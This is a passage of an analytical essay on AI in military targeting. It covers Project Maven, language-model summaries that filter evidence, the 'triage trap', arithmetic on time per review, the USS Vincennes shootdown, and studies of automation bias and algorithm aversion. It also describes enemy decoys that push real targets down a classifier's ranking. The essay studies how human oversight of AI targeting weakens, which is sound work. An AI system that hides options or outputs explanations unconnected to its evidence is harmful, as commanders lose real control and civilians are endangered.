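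Manson counted six points in the cycle where a human took part before Maven. By 2023 and 2024, software was replacing people at three of them, and at another the person was becoming a supervisor. A human still made the final decision to strike.

### What language models add

Large language models were added to Maven after the vision models. Manson told Bateman that they speed up the steps that lead to a decision rather than find targets in images. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude as scanning and summarising relevant documents for Maven. A former NGA technology chief quoted by CSIS says language models can also take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

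Palantir supplies the models through a layer called its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents, lists one tool that analyses documents users upload, another that gives them assistants equipped with their organisation's own information, and a third for building new functions without writing code. A Palantir blog post from March 2026 describes an assistant that receives detections from drone sensors and recommends next steps. It is unclear how many of these recommendations concern which target to strike. Albergotti wrote the same month that the models were far from being able to make targeting decisions.

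The Pentagon has since changed the models. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon's technology chief had said that all the Maven work had moved to other models months before, and that its users liked ChatGPT and Grok.

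*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) reports an unnamed NGA official's estimates of how AI has sped up targeting. The official told Manson that the United States could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, and that computer vision raised this to 1,000 and language models to 5,000. These estimates cover how many targets the military can hit, not how many it identifies correctly. CSIS concludes that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour, but the evidence CSIS gives is also about output.

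A summary also filters information, and it is harder to adjust than a threshold. Suppose a 40-page file on a military compound mentions once that part of the compound is now a school. If the summary omits this, the operator won't see the best reason to reject the target. The missing sentence has no score, so lowering a threshold won't bring it back. To find it, the operator would have to read the file, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

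### The triage trap

In *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, uses the title phrase for a pattern in which software determines which options reach the commander before the commander has weighed any. Military doctrine has many rules about who may decide and how authority can be delegated, but Talbert objects that they assume commanders can see their options.

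Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the machine recommended it. In the triage trap, the commander sees only one target and approves it, and the others never appear. One can tell the two apart by asking whether a perfectly sceptical operator could have found the mistake using only what was on the screen.

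In the warehouse example, the go/no-go operator approved a strike on a truckload of pipe. A classifier usually computes a score for every category it knows, so the screen could have shown "rocket launcher 0.87, pipes or timber 0.11". An operator who ignored the second score would have shown automation bias. This operator never saw that score, and so fell into the triage trap. Training operators to be sceptical helps with automation bias but does much less about the triage trap, because a sceptical operator still can't see what the software left out.

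Talbert cites the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a case of wrong weighting, in which people saw the relevant alternatives but discounted them. That seems doubtful for the shootdown of the Tornado, because little that the Patriot crew could see suggested a friendly aircraft. Missing alternatives and wrong weighting probably occur together quite often.

Talbert gives an example from a training exercise. Talbert's team, which played the enemy, used an AI system to monitor a hotel's surveillance cameras. A role-player from the opposing team left through a side exit with head lowered and in a simple disguise. This did not match what the model had learned to look for, so the system ranked that camera's feed lower and promoted higher-confidence matches from other cameras. Later, another sensor suggested that the person had left the building. An analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised the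 role-player by an uneven gait.

The analyst recovered the lost option because they had a clue from outside the ranking and could still access the raw footage. A go/no-go operator has neither such a clue nor access to the footage unless someone provides them.

An enemy can also exploit the ranking on purpose. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, where one side lost about half its force after decoys drew its strikes away from the real threats. A good decoy adds a false target to the list and can also push a real one so far down that nobody looks at it.

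One exercise and some contested press reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, are weak evidence, and Talbert offers the exercise only as an illustration. The basic mechanism hardly needs proof, because any useful threshold hides some options. But nobody has shown how often the hidden options would have changed a commander's decision.

Annett and Giordano place the same narrowing on a scale of autonomy. Their table, shortened here, has five levels:

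| Level | What the system does | Human role | Effect on judgement | What they require of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | People keep analytical control but may trust the data too much | Interpret and validate outputs |
| 2. Advisory | Prioritises options, predicts, shapes courses of action | Holds primary authority but relies on the system | Framing shapes perception before deliberation | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
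| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set limits | Oversees and can intervene | Engagement becomes shallower | Intervene at set points and hold enforced reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Exercises authority earlier, in design and authorisation | Apparent reliability leads to deference | Build in ethical constraints and accountability |
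| 5. High autonomy | Directs itself in complex environments | Keeps strategic oversight, away from the moment of action | Judgement no longer operates at the point of action | Test before deployment and set limits in doctrine |

Judged by what the system does, the go/no-go role belongs at level 2 and on-the-loop weapons at level 3 or 4. Narrowing begins at level 2, where the human still holds primary authority, so formal authority does not prevent it. However, the table is a framework rather than a finding. Annett and Giordano write that early intelligence systems have already demonstrated the narrowing, but they do not name one. The go/no-go role also fits level 2 awkwardly, because people at that level are supposed to question the model's logic, and an operator with only two buttons has no way to do so.

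### What a yes or no can correct

Arithmetic with illustrative numbers helps show how much an approval step can achieve. The numbers do not describe Maven or any other real system.

Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals and 90 percent are right, as with the middle threshold above. A weak reviewer catches 20 percent of the wrong proposals and mistakenly rejects 5 percent of the right ones. This reviewer approves 855 right proposals and 80 wrong ones, so 8.6 percent of the 935 approved proposals are wrong. A strong reviewer also mistakenly rejects 5 percent of the right proposals but catches 80 percent of the wrong ones. This reviewer approves 855 right proposals and 20 wrong ones, so 2.3 percent of the 875 approved proposals are wrong.

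In general, let *p* be the share of proposals that are right, *c* the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of right proposals that the reviewer mistakenly rejects. Then:

share of approved strikes that are wrong = (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) ÷ [(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) + *p*(1 − *r*)]

With no review, 10 percent of the strikes would be wrong, so the weak reviewer barely improves on the software. How much a reviewer improves on it depends on the gap between *c* and *r*. A high rejection rate is not evidence of careful checking. A reviewer who rejected a fifth of all proposals at random would approve 800, and 80 of them, still 10 percent, would be wrong.

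The number of wrong strikes also depends on how many targets the software proposes. If it made 5,000 proposals of the same quality, the weak reviewer would let through 400 wrong strikes instead of 80, even while being just as careful.

The person who sets the threshold may have more influence than the person who approves targets. At the highest threshold in the earlier table, the software proposes 500 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones. The weak reviewer would then approve 475 of the military vehicles and 8 of the civilian ones, so 1.7 percent of approvals would be wrong. That is a lower error rate than the strong reviewer's at the middle threshold, but the software also hides 400 more military vehicles from the operator.

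The operator cannot approve targets that the software leaves out. At the middle threshold, the software leaves out 600 of the 1,500 military vehicles, so even an operator who made no mistakes could approve only the other 900. Each military vehicle the operator mistakenly rejects reduces that total further.

When the software leaves out real targets, it can endanger civilians as well as hinder the attacker. Suppose one rocket launcher stands beside a clinic and scores 0.83, while another stands in an empty field, half covered by a net, and scores 0.78. With the threshold at 0.80, the operator sees only the first. Rejecting it spares the clinic for now, but the software still does not show the launcher in the field. A commander who badly wants to destroy a launcher must then choose between hitting the one beside the clinic and hitting nothing.

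### Checking with the same data

How well a reviewer judges proposals depends on what the reviewer can see, as well as on care and skill. The wrong proposals that reach the screen passed the threshold because they look like targets in the data the software used. A reviewer who sees the same image is likely to be fooled by many of them too.

Suppose that the model misread a clear picture in 30 of the 100 wrong proposals, and that the other 70 come from faulty data, such as an old image or a wrong database entry. A reviewer who sees only the model's data might catch 18 of the 30 and perhaps 2 of the 70, for a total of 20, the weak reviewer's score. The same person, no more diligent than before but given a fresh image from another source, might catch 80 percent of both kinds, which is the strong reviewer's score.

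People make this kind of mistake without AI. Albergotti reports that human analysts, not software, put the Iranian compound containing a school on the American target list, and that later reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt its inclusion.

Whitworth wants several overlapping sources behind each identification, which is the right remedy if the sources are independent. Having 179 feeds does not guarantee independence, because two reports that come from the same old database entry amount to one source even if they arrive through different feeds. Annett and Giordano describe a worse version, in which a military judges the effects of its strikes through the same data systems that led to them. The results then seem to confirm the original identification, whether or not it was right.

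### Human staffs narrow the options too

Even without such software, commanders have never seen every option, because their staffs vet and rank targets first, as in the NATO process that Ekelhof describes. Taking Maven away would therefore not give a commander a full view of the battlefield.

The reply is strong because the old filter was often worse. CSIS notes that some drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan went unwatched for lack of analysts. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Analysts must have missed targets and warning signs all the time, without anyone choosing which ones.

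Narrowing the choice of targets is not new, and it isn't a fault in itself. But its speed, its visibility, and a commander's ability to ask about it may have changed.

Using Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That leaves far fewer people who might remember a doubtful image or a target that somebody set aside. A single model with a single threshold also makes the same mistake wherever it runs, whereas analysts tend to have different blind spots, so one may catch what another missed.

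Software could well make target selection more visible than a human staff would. An analyst who dismisses an image may leave no record, whereas a program can keep every detection, score and threshold. Manson has heard the argument that Maven's tagged data could make strikes easier to trace afterwards. A shared fault may also be easier to find and fix. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. But a log helps the person approving a strike only if they can look up the rejected alternatives when making the decision.

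The software compares worst with human staff when the operator wants to ask why a target was chosen. A commander can ask an intelligence officer what else the staff considered, why they dropped it and how sure they are. The officer may answer badly, but the commander can press for a better answer, and the officer can go back and check and is responsible for what they say. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson describes an Army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea of why the machine had flagged each target.

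A user can now ask a language model assistant in plain English why the software marked a truck as a target, but the assistant is a different model from the one that found the truck. It can build a plausible explanation from the label, the score and the documents attached to them. Unless engineers have connected it to the evidence that produced the score, that explanation may have little to do with why the vision model put a box around the truck.

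## How much time each approval gets

An operator who wants to know why the software flagged a truck needs time to ask and time to check the answer. The average amount available follows from a simple relation:

time per target = reviewers × working time ÷ proposals

The go/no-go operator in the warehouse example had an hour to decide on about thirty proposals, or about two minutes for each. A second operator would have doubled that time, but if the program had also proposed twice as many targets, it would have fallen back to about two minutes.

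The relation assumes that reviewers work in parallel, each on a different target. If one commander must consent to every strike, that step has only one reviewer, however large the staff. If two people must examine each target separately, each has half as long per target.

### A thousand decisions an hour

The 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first, in late 2020, troops used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank at an Army base, and the system passed the target to a Marine missile launcher, which hit it. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the "digital target pass" took 743 minutes. By 2024 it took less than one. These figures measure how fast a target passes from one part of the force to another, which doesn't show whether anyone has checked it. St Clair (2025),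 in *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*, describes a later exercise in which troops tested drones and counter-drone defences while sharing targeting data through Maven.

Probasco's original report on Scarlet Dragon contains two numbers that have become well known. It presents one as a result, that 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 from 2003. The other, 1,000 decisions an hour, is a hope that Army leaders had for firing units in general. The report counts both "choosing and dismissing targets" as decisions, so the thousand includes rejected targets. A subheading in Military Times merged the two numbers into a goal for 20 people or fewer to "identify and strike 1,000 targets per hour", which is a stronger claim than the report supports.

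A thousand decisions an hour would mean one every 3.6 seconds for the unit as a whole. If 20 people worked in parallel, each would have 72 seconds per decision. With 2,000 people, each would have two hours.

The 72-second average could understate the time available for the decisions that matter most. Suppose 900 of the thousand are easy dismissals that take 10 seconds each. They use 150 of the 1,200 minutes that 20 people have between them in an hour, which leaves ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100. The actual split between strikes and dismissals is unknown.

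This average could also be too high. The teams in Scarlet Dragon had to find, identify and locate targets, filter out the unlawful ones, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. If only five of the 20 spend their time on approvals, the average falls to 18 seconds.

Proposals don't arrive at even intervals either. Suppose they arrive at random, one every 72 seconds on average, and the reviewer averages 60 seconds on each. In the standard queueing model, where review times also vary widely, the average proposal in the long run waits five minutes before the reviewer opens it. If the reviewer slows to an average of 70 seconds, the wait grows to about 41 minutes. Superiors would notice that backlog, and the images in the queue would get older. The reviewer may therefore feel pressed to hurry even if no one has ordered it.

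### What a check involves

Whether 72 seconds is enough depends on what the reviewer has to do in that time. A check that could lead to a rejection would normally cover the following:

- **Fresh imagery.** The reviewer needs a recent picture, preferably from a different sensor, to see whether the object is still there and is what the label says. Someone may have to move a drone or wait for a satellite.
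- **Civilian presence.** One picture shows who is there now. Finding out who comes and goes means watching for a while, and faster computers do not shorten this, because a school that is empty at six in the morning fills up at eight whatever the software does.
- **Proportionality.** The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The reviewer needs an estimate of both, and the estimate changes with the weapon and the hour.
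- **Legal advice.** A lawyer has to see the same material and have time to ask about it.

Militaries seldom publish how long these steps take. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of other uses for such software, gives a 72-hour lead time for planning American air missions. But that period also covers choosing weapons, allocating aircraft and crews, and writing orders, so it doesn't show how long anyone examines a target.

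Suppose the four steps take one person 3, 10, 5 and 5 minutes. Twenty people could then check about 52 targets in an hour, and checking a thousand in that time would take about 383 people. Splitting the steps among several people would give the commander an answer sooner but wouldn't reduce the total work.

Much of the checking can happen in advance, as it did for Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, so that the last person only has to confirm that nothing has changed. 72 seconds may be plenty for that, but it is far too little if software has just proposed the target and nobody else has looked at it.

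### Inherent and induced time pressure

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes between inherent and induced scarcity of time. Inherent scarcity comes from the threat itself. The paper's example is nuclear early warning, where a missile's flight time limits how long anyone can deliberate. Induced scarcity comes from the operator's own side, when software produces targets faster than people can review them and superiors press the reviewers to keep up. The paper's example is Gaza, where a source told reporters of spending about 20 seconds on each target.

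A commander can order changes that remove induced pressure, for example by capping the number of proposals per reviewer, adding reviewers, ending rewards for output, or letting reviewers postpone a decision without giving a reason. A commander cannot extend the deadline set by a missile already in the air.

Many cases fall between the two. A rocket launcher on a truck may drive away in ten minutes, and troops under fire cannot wait for a full legal review. Both deadlines are real, but a launcher that gets away is a lost opportunity, which may or may not lead to deaths later.

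The main objection to relying on orders is that an enemy may be speeding up too. Amoroso and colleagues report that fear of falling behind already shapes the doctrines of the leading military powers. A commander who slows down alone might lose battles, so to that commander the pressure looks inherent. This objection is serious when two forces are hunting each other's launchers, but it justifies haste much less when the target is a building or a man at home and poses no immediate threat.

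### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was carrying some 290 people, over the Persian Gulf. Firing required a human's consent, which Captain Rogers gave by turning the firing key himself. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, reconstructed the last minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

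The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles to them. That morning the ship was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. The Airbus took off from there for Dubai at about 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late, and the ship's radar picked it up 47 nautical miles away.

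The airliner's transponder sent a civilian code throughout the flight, but an operator on the Vincennes briefly saw a military code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. That code could well have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the device that requests these codes pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew on. Word spread that an F-14 was coming, and a crew member labelled the track as an F-14 on the large display. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this.

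The ship repeatedly radioed warnings and got no answer. The airliner's pilot, busy with the climb and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. Rogers told his superiors he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and they agreed on condition that he warned it first. At 20 miles he held his fire, partly because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and the Vincennes made a full-rudder turn at 30 knots to aim the other. Equipment fell and lights flickered in the room where the crew was trying to identify the aircraft.

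At about 15 miles the petty officer responsible for relaying track information began to report that the aircraft was descending. Aegis had recorded the opposite:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 11,230 |
| 14 | 12,000 |
| 12 | 12,370 |
| 10 | 12,950 |
| 8 (missile hits) | 13,500 |

Several of the crew later remembered the aircraft being at about 7,800 feet. According to the tapes, it was at that height while falling towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

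About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Rogers first became aware of a possible threat three minutes and 40 seconds before that decision. For much of this time he was attending to the boats. General George Crist, then head of Central Command, judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. The first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision.

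Reading the altitude would have taken a few seconds. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the figure on a console in front of him but passed on the report without looking, and later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. The large display Rogers was using could not show altitude. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who examined the case for the Navy suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which the petty officer, once convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, unconsciously made later evidence fit. If they were right, another minute would have helped only if someone had used it to recheck the console.

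In their endorsements of the report, Crist and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought that unlikely, because an aircraft nine miles away could have attacked even from 13,000 feet. But Rogers had already held fire once when evidence was missing, so a correct report of a climb might have made him wait again. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

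A second American ship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft at the same time. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat. This suggests that the strain aboard the Vincennes contributed to the error, although the comparison is imperfect. The Sides was not in a gun battle, and its captain based his judgement partly on how far from the ship the aircraft would pass.

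Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* repeats a later, competing explanation. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, and the system then switched it to 4131. In this account, Rogers asked about 4474 after the computer had given that number to a descending US Navy jet, so the answer he got accurately described the jet instead of the airliner. Fogarty found no mix-up of track numbers over the ships' data link. But his timeline shows an operator selecting track 4474 when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, and the ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots when it was about 380. If the later explanation is right, the computer's reuse of track numbers helped mislead the crew, and stress explains less of their mistake.

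The case is good evidence that required human consent can fail within minutes, even when correct data are available. It is poor evidence about AI, because Aegis did not learn from data, identify the type of aircraft or recommend firing. The crew believed one another over the machine, which is nearly the opposite of following a machine's advice too readily. A program using the recorded altitude would not have made the crew's mistake of thinking the aircraft was descending, which could be an argument for automation. But a program following the same rules might still have fired, because the aircraft had also come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had ignored its warnings. Crowe thought the crew would have had to treat it as possibly hostile even without the F-14 label.

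Most of the pressure on Rogers came from the situation itself, and telling him to take his time would not have helped. When the ship launched its missiles, the aircraft was about a minute and a half away at its recorded speed. Decisions made earlier could have given him more time. Crowe pointed out that the Aegis radar's long range normally gives operators more time, but that they lose this advantage when they work close to an airfield. Fogarty recommended that airliners climb to 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf, so that ships could rule them out as threats by altitude alone.

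### When faster software leaves more time

Fast software can give people more time to think, which is the best reply to worries about speed. Suppose a mobile launcher will stay in place for 30 minutes, and the staff need 25 minutes to gather images, locate it and find an available weapon. That leaves the commander five minutes to decide. If software does the preparation in two minutes, the commander has 28. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, made a similar case during the war with Iran, saying that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

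Much of the time that software saves was not spent on judgement. Probasco describes the process without Maven as manual, inefficient and prone to error at every step from collecting data to matching munitions. Slow procedures also did not prevent disasters. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the American strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which happened despite large staffs and rigorous processes.

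The reply holds only if the saved time goes to review. Take a team of 20 with 1,200 minutes of working time between them in an hour. Before the software arrives, each target needs 30 minutes of preparation and gets 10 minutes of review, so the team handles 30 targets. The software then cuts preparation to 2 minutes:

| Targets per hour | Preparation per target | Review per target |
|---|---|---|
| 30, before the software | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
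| 30 | 2 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 100 | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 300 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

A commander could more than triple the number of targets without shortening any review, so higher output doesn't by itself mean worse checking. Beyond 100 targets an hour, each additional target leaves less time to review the others. The commander could also use the saving to cut staff. With 6 people instead of 20, the team would still handle 30 targets, but each review would again last 10 minutes.

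Checking the software's work also takes time. Amoroso and colleagues argue that in nuclear early warning this may cancel out the time the software saved. Even a very accurate system makes rare mistakes that nobody can predict case by case, including some a human would not make, and it is often too opaque for anyone to explain its answer quickly. The argument applies less strongly to conventional strikes, because the commander can usually limit the number of targets. If the reviewers in the table needed 10 minutes to verify what the software had prepared, they would have 28 minutes left for judgement at 30 targets an hour and none at 100.

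The limited evidence suggests that armed forces have used much of the time saved to process more targets. According to Probasco, General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when Scarlet Dragon began, judged the project's progress by targeting efficiency. If the military had used all of the fivefold rise in daily capacity that came with language models, the same reviewers working the same hours would have had a fifth as long for each target. GZERO Media reports Manson's view that the ability to cross-check is eroding. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

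Testing CSIS's claim that Maven speeds up targeting without making it less rigorous would require knowing how many reviewers there were, how many hours they worked and how many targets were proposed, including those rejected. Central Command has published only the number of targets struck. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* puts that number at more than 13,000 in Iran by 9 April 2026.

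## Why reviewers tend to agree with the machine

A reviewer with ten minutes for each target may still approve nearly everything the software proposes. The usual explanation is automation bias, which was Sharkey's objection to the go/no-go role. Experiments have produced different estimates of how strong this bias is, and in one of them soldiers trusted software less than they trusted people. Operators may also agree because they fear blame or because the software is right.

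### Two kinds of error

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. An error of commission means acting on wrong advice, for example approving a strike on a load of pipe because it is labelled "rocket launcher" on the screen. An error of omission means failing to act because the machine gave no alert. If the software normally marks schools on the map but misses one, an operator who relies on the marks may overlook a playground that is plainly visible in the picture.

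An operator who must approve each strike can wrongly follow the machine's recommendation (an error of commission) or miss a problem it doesn't flag (an error of omission). A supervisor on the loop, who can stop strikes but doesn't have to approve them, is more prone to omission, because a mistaken attack goes ahead if nothing on the console prompts the supervisor to look.

Amoroso and colleagues use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work to explain why operators readily agree with the machine. Kahneman's phrase "what you see is all there is" describes how people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and ignore what is missing. The operator can see the proposed target, but the reasons to reject it usually take effort to find. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one meets, adds to this effect. An operator who reads "87 percent"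 before looking at the image will probably end up more confident than one who looked at the image first. Both effects are stronger under a deadline, when people tend to accept their first quick answer. Amoroso and colleagues argue that these findings apply to targeting, but they did not test any operators.

Concern about automation bias predates current AI. M. L. Cummings wrote about it in time-critical decision support in 2004. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites that work to support the point that time pressure and complexity can make human oversight more formal than meaningful. However, much of the early research studied pilots and cockpit automation, often with small samples.

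### What people do when the machine disagrees

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports a much larger test, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. After answering, they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

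Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. There were only two possible answers, so if the advice was right half the time, it also matched the participant's first answer about half the time, leaving no reason to switch. Participants therefore probably switched in nearly half the rounds where the adviser disagreed with them.

Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least AI background switched after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The estimates for people with the most background are based on a small group, since only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Participants who got every practice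 round of the task right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference in two simulations of drone strikes, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

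When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. The robot's appearance hardly mattered: in the online experiment, participants reversed in 65 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that communicated by text box and 68 percent with a talking humanoid.

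The symbol was no longer on the screen, so these people were relying on a shaky memory of it, not ignoring evidence in front of them. Somebody who is right 70 percent of the time, and believes the robot is right 80 percent of the time, ought to switch when the two disagree. They also couldn't easily discover that the robot was guessing. Nobody told them which answers were correct, and a person and a robot with those accuracies would disagree in four or five rounds out of twelve, close to the six or so that random answers produced. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was good at the task, even though it had introduced itself as fallible. A go/no-go operator looking at a six-minute-old still image similarly has little evidence of their own and doesn't soon learn whether the last approval was right.

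### When people distrust the machine

Other studies have found algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when they have reason to think it is better than their own judgement. According to *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people rely too little on algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people can rely too much on algorithmic advice relative to human judgement.

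The largest military experiment found aversion to AI-provided intelligence. For *Black Box Warfare*, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians were likely to die (Shereshevsky, 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). More detailed information closed the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars keep assuming it without data.

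This is the best reason to doubt that soldiers simply obey software. But people can trust a program less than a colleague and still trust both too much. If participants approved 80 percent of bad proposals from officers and 70 percent of bad proposals from the system, they would show aversion to the algorithm and still approve most of its bad proposals. Closing the gap is an improvement only if the additional approvals go to good proposals. According to the abstract, explanations made participants evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully, which is encouraging. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

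The Australian Army Research Centre reports experiments in which AI inputs made no detectable difference to people's decisions, good or bad. The participants seemed confident enough in what they could see for themselves. The centre warns against assuming the same would happen on a battlefield.

Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a deadly case of aversion to machine advice, saying that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected this. The Navy's own reconstruction does not quite support them. Aegis did not identify aircraft types, and the captain's adviser never looked at the altitude on the console, so could not have rejected it.

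The results are less contradictory than they look. People seem to disagree with the machine when they have good evidence of their own, as the Australians and the best performers in the nine-country study did, or when they have seen it fail. In experiments where participants learn the true answer after each decision, such as those in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, people trust accurate aids more than inaccurate ones. Targeting often lacks that feedback. If nobody visits the site of a strike, the operator may never find out that the truck was carrying pipe.

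### What training changes

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8 percent of cases and the civilians in 18 percent. The study's raw figures are lower, at 3.9 and 9.0 percent, apparently because they are percentages of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

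Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. That looks doubtful, because only about half the rounds would have had correct advice, so people would have had to refuse roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The scoring is a likelier explanation. The study counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, so it seems to have recorded a rejection when people started with the right answer and kept it.

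The gap in following wrong advice is more solid, but we cannot tell from this study whether training caused it. Before receiving any advice, the cadets got 77 percent right in practice, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. They also took the test three years later than the civilians, when chatbots had become common. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and AI background, but neither predicted who would follow wrong advice, so knowing about AI, which mattered in the nine-country study, does not obviously explain why the cadets did better.

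The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but whether it was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches what a system can do. In this experiment, though, the description was unrelated to accuracy, because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right. In the field, relying on such descriptions would protect the cadets only if somebody had tested the system honestly under similar conditions.

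Working with a machine for a long time does not seem to make people either immune or especially vulnerable to its influence. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in command exercises with an assistant, a robot for 41 of them and a person for the rest. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, even at the civilians' expense, 48 percent changed their answer, and the share was almost the same for robot and human assistants. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

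No cadets answered three times without advice, so some of the change in answers may come from being asked again. Still, the change suggests that people are open to whichever consideration someone has just raised. A go/no-go screen normally shows only the case for striking.

### Blame and backlogs

An operator can approve a doubtful target without any error of judgement. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who wrongly overrides the system will take the blame personally, with likely damage to their career, whereas one who goes along with a bad recommendation can blame the AI.

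A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Take an operator who cares only about avoiding blame. That operator should reject a proposal when:

chance that the proposal is wrong > blame for a wrong rejection ÷ (blame for a wrong rejection + blame for a wrong approval)

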